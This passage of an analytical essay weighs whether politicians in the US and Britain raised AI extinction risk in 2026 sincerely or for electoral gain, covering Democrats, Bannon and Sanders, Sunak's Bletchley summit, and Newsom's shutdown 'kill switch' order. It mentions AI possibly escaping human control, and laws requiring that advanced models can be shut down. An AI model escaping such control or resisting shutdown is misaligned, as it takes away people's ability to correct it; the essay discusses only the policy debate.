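Democrats also received conflicting advice. In *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*, the climate campaigner McKibben (2026) saw a chance for a politician to take a "career-defining stance" that combined unease about AI and global warming. But some party strategists wanted candidates to go easy on AI to avoid provoking the industry's super PACs, according to a Politico report that Chabria cited.

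### Extinction, data centres and billionaires

Many Democrats linked the risk of extinction to issues voters already cared about. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, called AI an existential risk and wanted to halt frontier research. He also wanted to stop insurers from using AI to deny medical care and employers from using it to hire and fire people. Only the halt would do much to prevent extinction, but voters who doubted that risk could still support the other two proposals.

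In other cases politicians have set the new subject aside in favor of the older one. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York, told supporters that "Silicon Valley billionaires want us to believe that AI robots will destroy humanity" and that the bigger threat was "the tech oligarchs themselves". Her view is close to Trump's suspicion that the warnings serve somebody's interests, although she and Trump suspect different people. Yet Ocasio-Cortez also co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill. She may think that both dangers have the same cause, a few rich people who answer to nobody, or she may have judged that her supporters would respond more readily to an attack on billionaires.

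At a rally in a closely fought New York district on 16 September, the Democratic candidate Cait Conley drew cheers by promising to ban data centres, and nobody directly mentioned the wider risks of AI. The Associated Press reported that some local candidates feared the industry would spend against them as it had against Alex Bores. Bores defended the focus on data centres, saying that people were directing all their worries about AI into those fights because data centres were where AI was first "meeting democracy".

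### The charge of a planned panic

Some of Trump's supporters thought the Democrats had timed the alarm for the election. Sasha Stone, a commentator who trusts Republicans more than Democrats with AI, called it an October surprise that had arrived in September. She thought Democrats needed young people to vote, knew young people disliked AI, and hoped fear would bring them to the polls. Sacks similarly spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to "alarm the public".

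Democrats did see an opportunity, as the charge says. Obama discussed the campaign trail openly at a fundraiser, and the Associated Press reported that Democrats sensed a political opening. But they did not produce the events they were reacting to. Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei work or worked at a company with its own reasons for speaking, and Elon Musk, who agreed with Amodei, spent heavily on the Republican side. Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's Republican opponent, called for a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. Many local Democratic candidates also avoided the subject, which would be odd if the party had planned a panic for the midterms.

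Sincere Democrats would have done much of what looks calculated. A politician who learns that experts fear human extinction within a decade ought to say so in public, propose a response and criticise a president who refuses to act. Whatever each of them believed, Democrats could give this message more easily than Republicans because they were out of power and did not have to defend the government's record. Stone also wrote that AI was dangerous and needed safeguards, so she disagreed with the Democrats less about the risk than about who should manage it.

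### Bannon beside Sanders

The dispute crosses party lines. On 15 September Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and nearly 300 people attended, including religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders warned that AI might escape human control. Bannon said, "We're not doomers," but also said he would not give the companies "carte blanche". The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

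Sanders and Bannon agreed about the AI companies but agreed on little about what to do. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A treaty would probably require each country to let the other's inspectors check its work, which would be hard to arrange while expelling every Chinese researcher. Their alliance could help block a law that favoured the industry, but they would struggle to agree on a law of their own.

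Bannon complained that anyone who did not want to accelerate was accused of wanting America to lose. His answer to Johnson's argument about China was that the United States could slow down without falling behind if it cut China off from American technology. Whether this would work depends on how much Chinese companies still need from America.

An article in The American Conservative argued for restraint on more traditional grounds, saying that conservatives want to preserve institutions and a way of life, and that few things threaten to change these faster than AI. It listed Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as sceptics, and contrasted them with an optimistic White House and much of the party in Congress. Religious conservatives have also raised concerns. In October 2025 the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, an early supporter of Trump,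 signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

A politician who disagrees with their own party leader is less likely to be raising the risk to help the party, but may still be acting out of personal ambition. Galbraith (2026) described Vance's position in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* as a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy when they wanted to move beyond Trump.

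### Two British cases

Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley in November 2023 looks more like a bid for prestige than an attack on opponents. The Conservatives were far behind in the polls, and the summit placed Sunak among foreign leaders and the heads of AI companies. He followed it with an on-stage conversation with Elon Musk. He did not use the danger against Labour in the 2024 manifesto, an obvious place to do so. The institute he founded still tests AI models, so he achieved something practical even if prestige was part of the aim.

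The Greens were more open about tactics in September 2026. A source told Sky News, in the report carried by Radio Royal, that the party hoped to make ministers "recognise the urgency of the situation" by ramping up its rhetoric. The government had banned trade with illegal Israeli settlements, an issue on which party insiders thought they had been ahead. The ban encouraged them, and they wanted technology to be the next such pressure point. The party chose its words for effect, but its stated purpose was to change government policy, and a small party that sincerely wanted a worldwide AI regulator would have few other ways to get one.

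### Four politicians

Trump and Bannon on the right, and Ossoff and Newsom on the left, show how far the three tests can go.

| Politician | View held before it paid? | Any cost? | Action in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | His officials held it by 2025 | Perhaps votes; his investments could gain | Mixed |
| Bannon | Yes, by June 2025 | A public split with Trump | No answer; he holds no office |
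| Ossoff | Partly; the urgency was new | Possibly some donors | Too early to tell |
| Newsom | Partly; he had vetoed a stricter bill | Possibly support in Silicon Valley | Yes |

The denial in Trump's government predates the midterm campaign. Transformer reported in October 2025 that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had dismissed existential risk and that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". It is harder to assess whether Trump's position works against his own interests. It put him at odds with most voters on data centres, including many Republicans. But his financial disclosures for 2026 show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He might have bought the shares because he believed in AI, but owning them might also have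 been his reason for praising it.

Trump's actions do not match the word "hoax" very well. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that in June 2026, AI executives who had supported his deregulation complained that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. In September, Trump boasted that his government had already stopped Amodei and others from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He may believe that people can misuse AI but that AI itself will never take over, which would make his words and actions consistent. His posts don't make that distinction, and the tests can't show whether he has thought about it.

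Bannon passes the first test easily. In June 2025, more than a year before the alarm, he said on his podcast that advanced AI "must be stopped", according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that he also signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition. Opposing Trump could weaken his influence in the White House, but he may lose little support among his own followers, who share his long-standing hostility to technology billionaires, especially Musk.

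Ossoff had supported tougher AI rules and criticised the use of generated images and voices in campaign advertisements before September, but without the same urgency. In mid-August, CBS News' *Ossoff rallies Atlanta, targets Trump and Collins* described a rally speech about prices, the war with Iran and his opponent, with no mention of AI. Early voting was a month away when he spoke in Athens, where he opened by asking the crowd to help defeat that opponent (Ossoff, 2026, *Yesterday’s rally in Athens*). He may have become more urgent about AI for electoral advantage, or because he had read Coxon's warning five days earlier.

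He was still warning of human extinction in his victory speech, after the headlines had faded and he no longer needed votes. It is unclear how much his position hurt his campaign, because the AI industry's donations were a small part of what a Senate race costs. He had also asked the White House about its overdue rules for screening synthetic DNA, which are relevant to the bioterrorism he warned about. From January he will be in the majority and can press for the hearings and inspectors he called for.

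Newsom's record is the longest and least consistent of the four. In 2024 he vetoed a bill by Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. In 2025 he signed Wiener's weaker law on catastrophic risks. His order of September 2026 then told officials to consider requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, which was much the same idea he had vetoed. He has acted more than the other three, even though technology companies in his state could finance his rivals. His actions could reflect a growing fear of the technology or a judgment about what Democratic primary voters would want in 2028.
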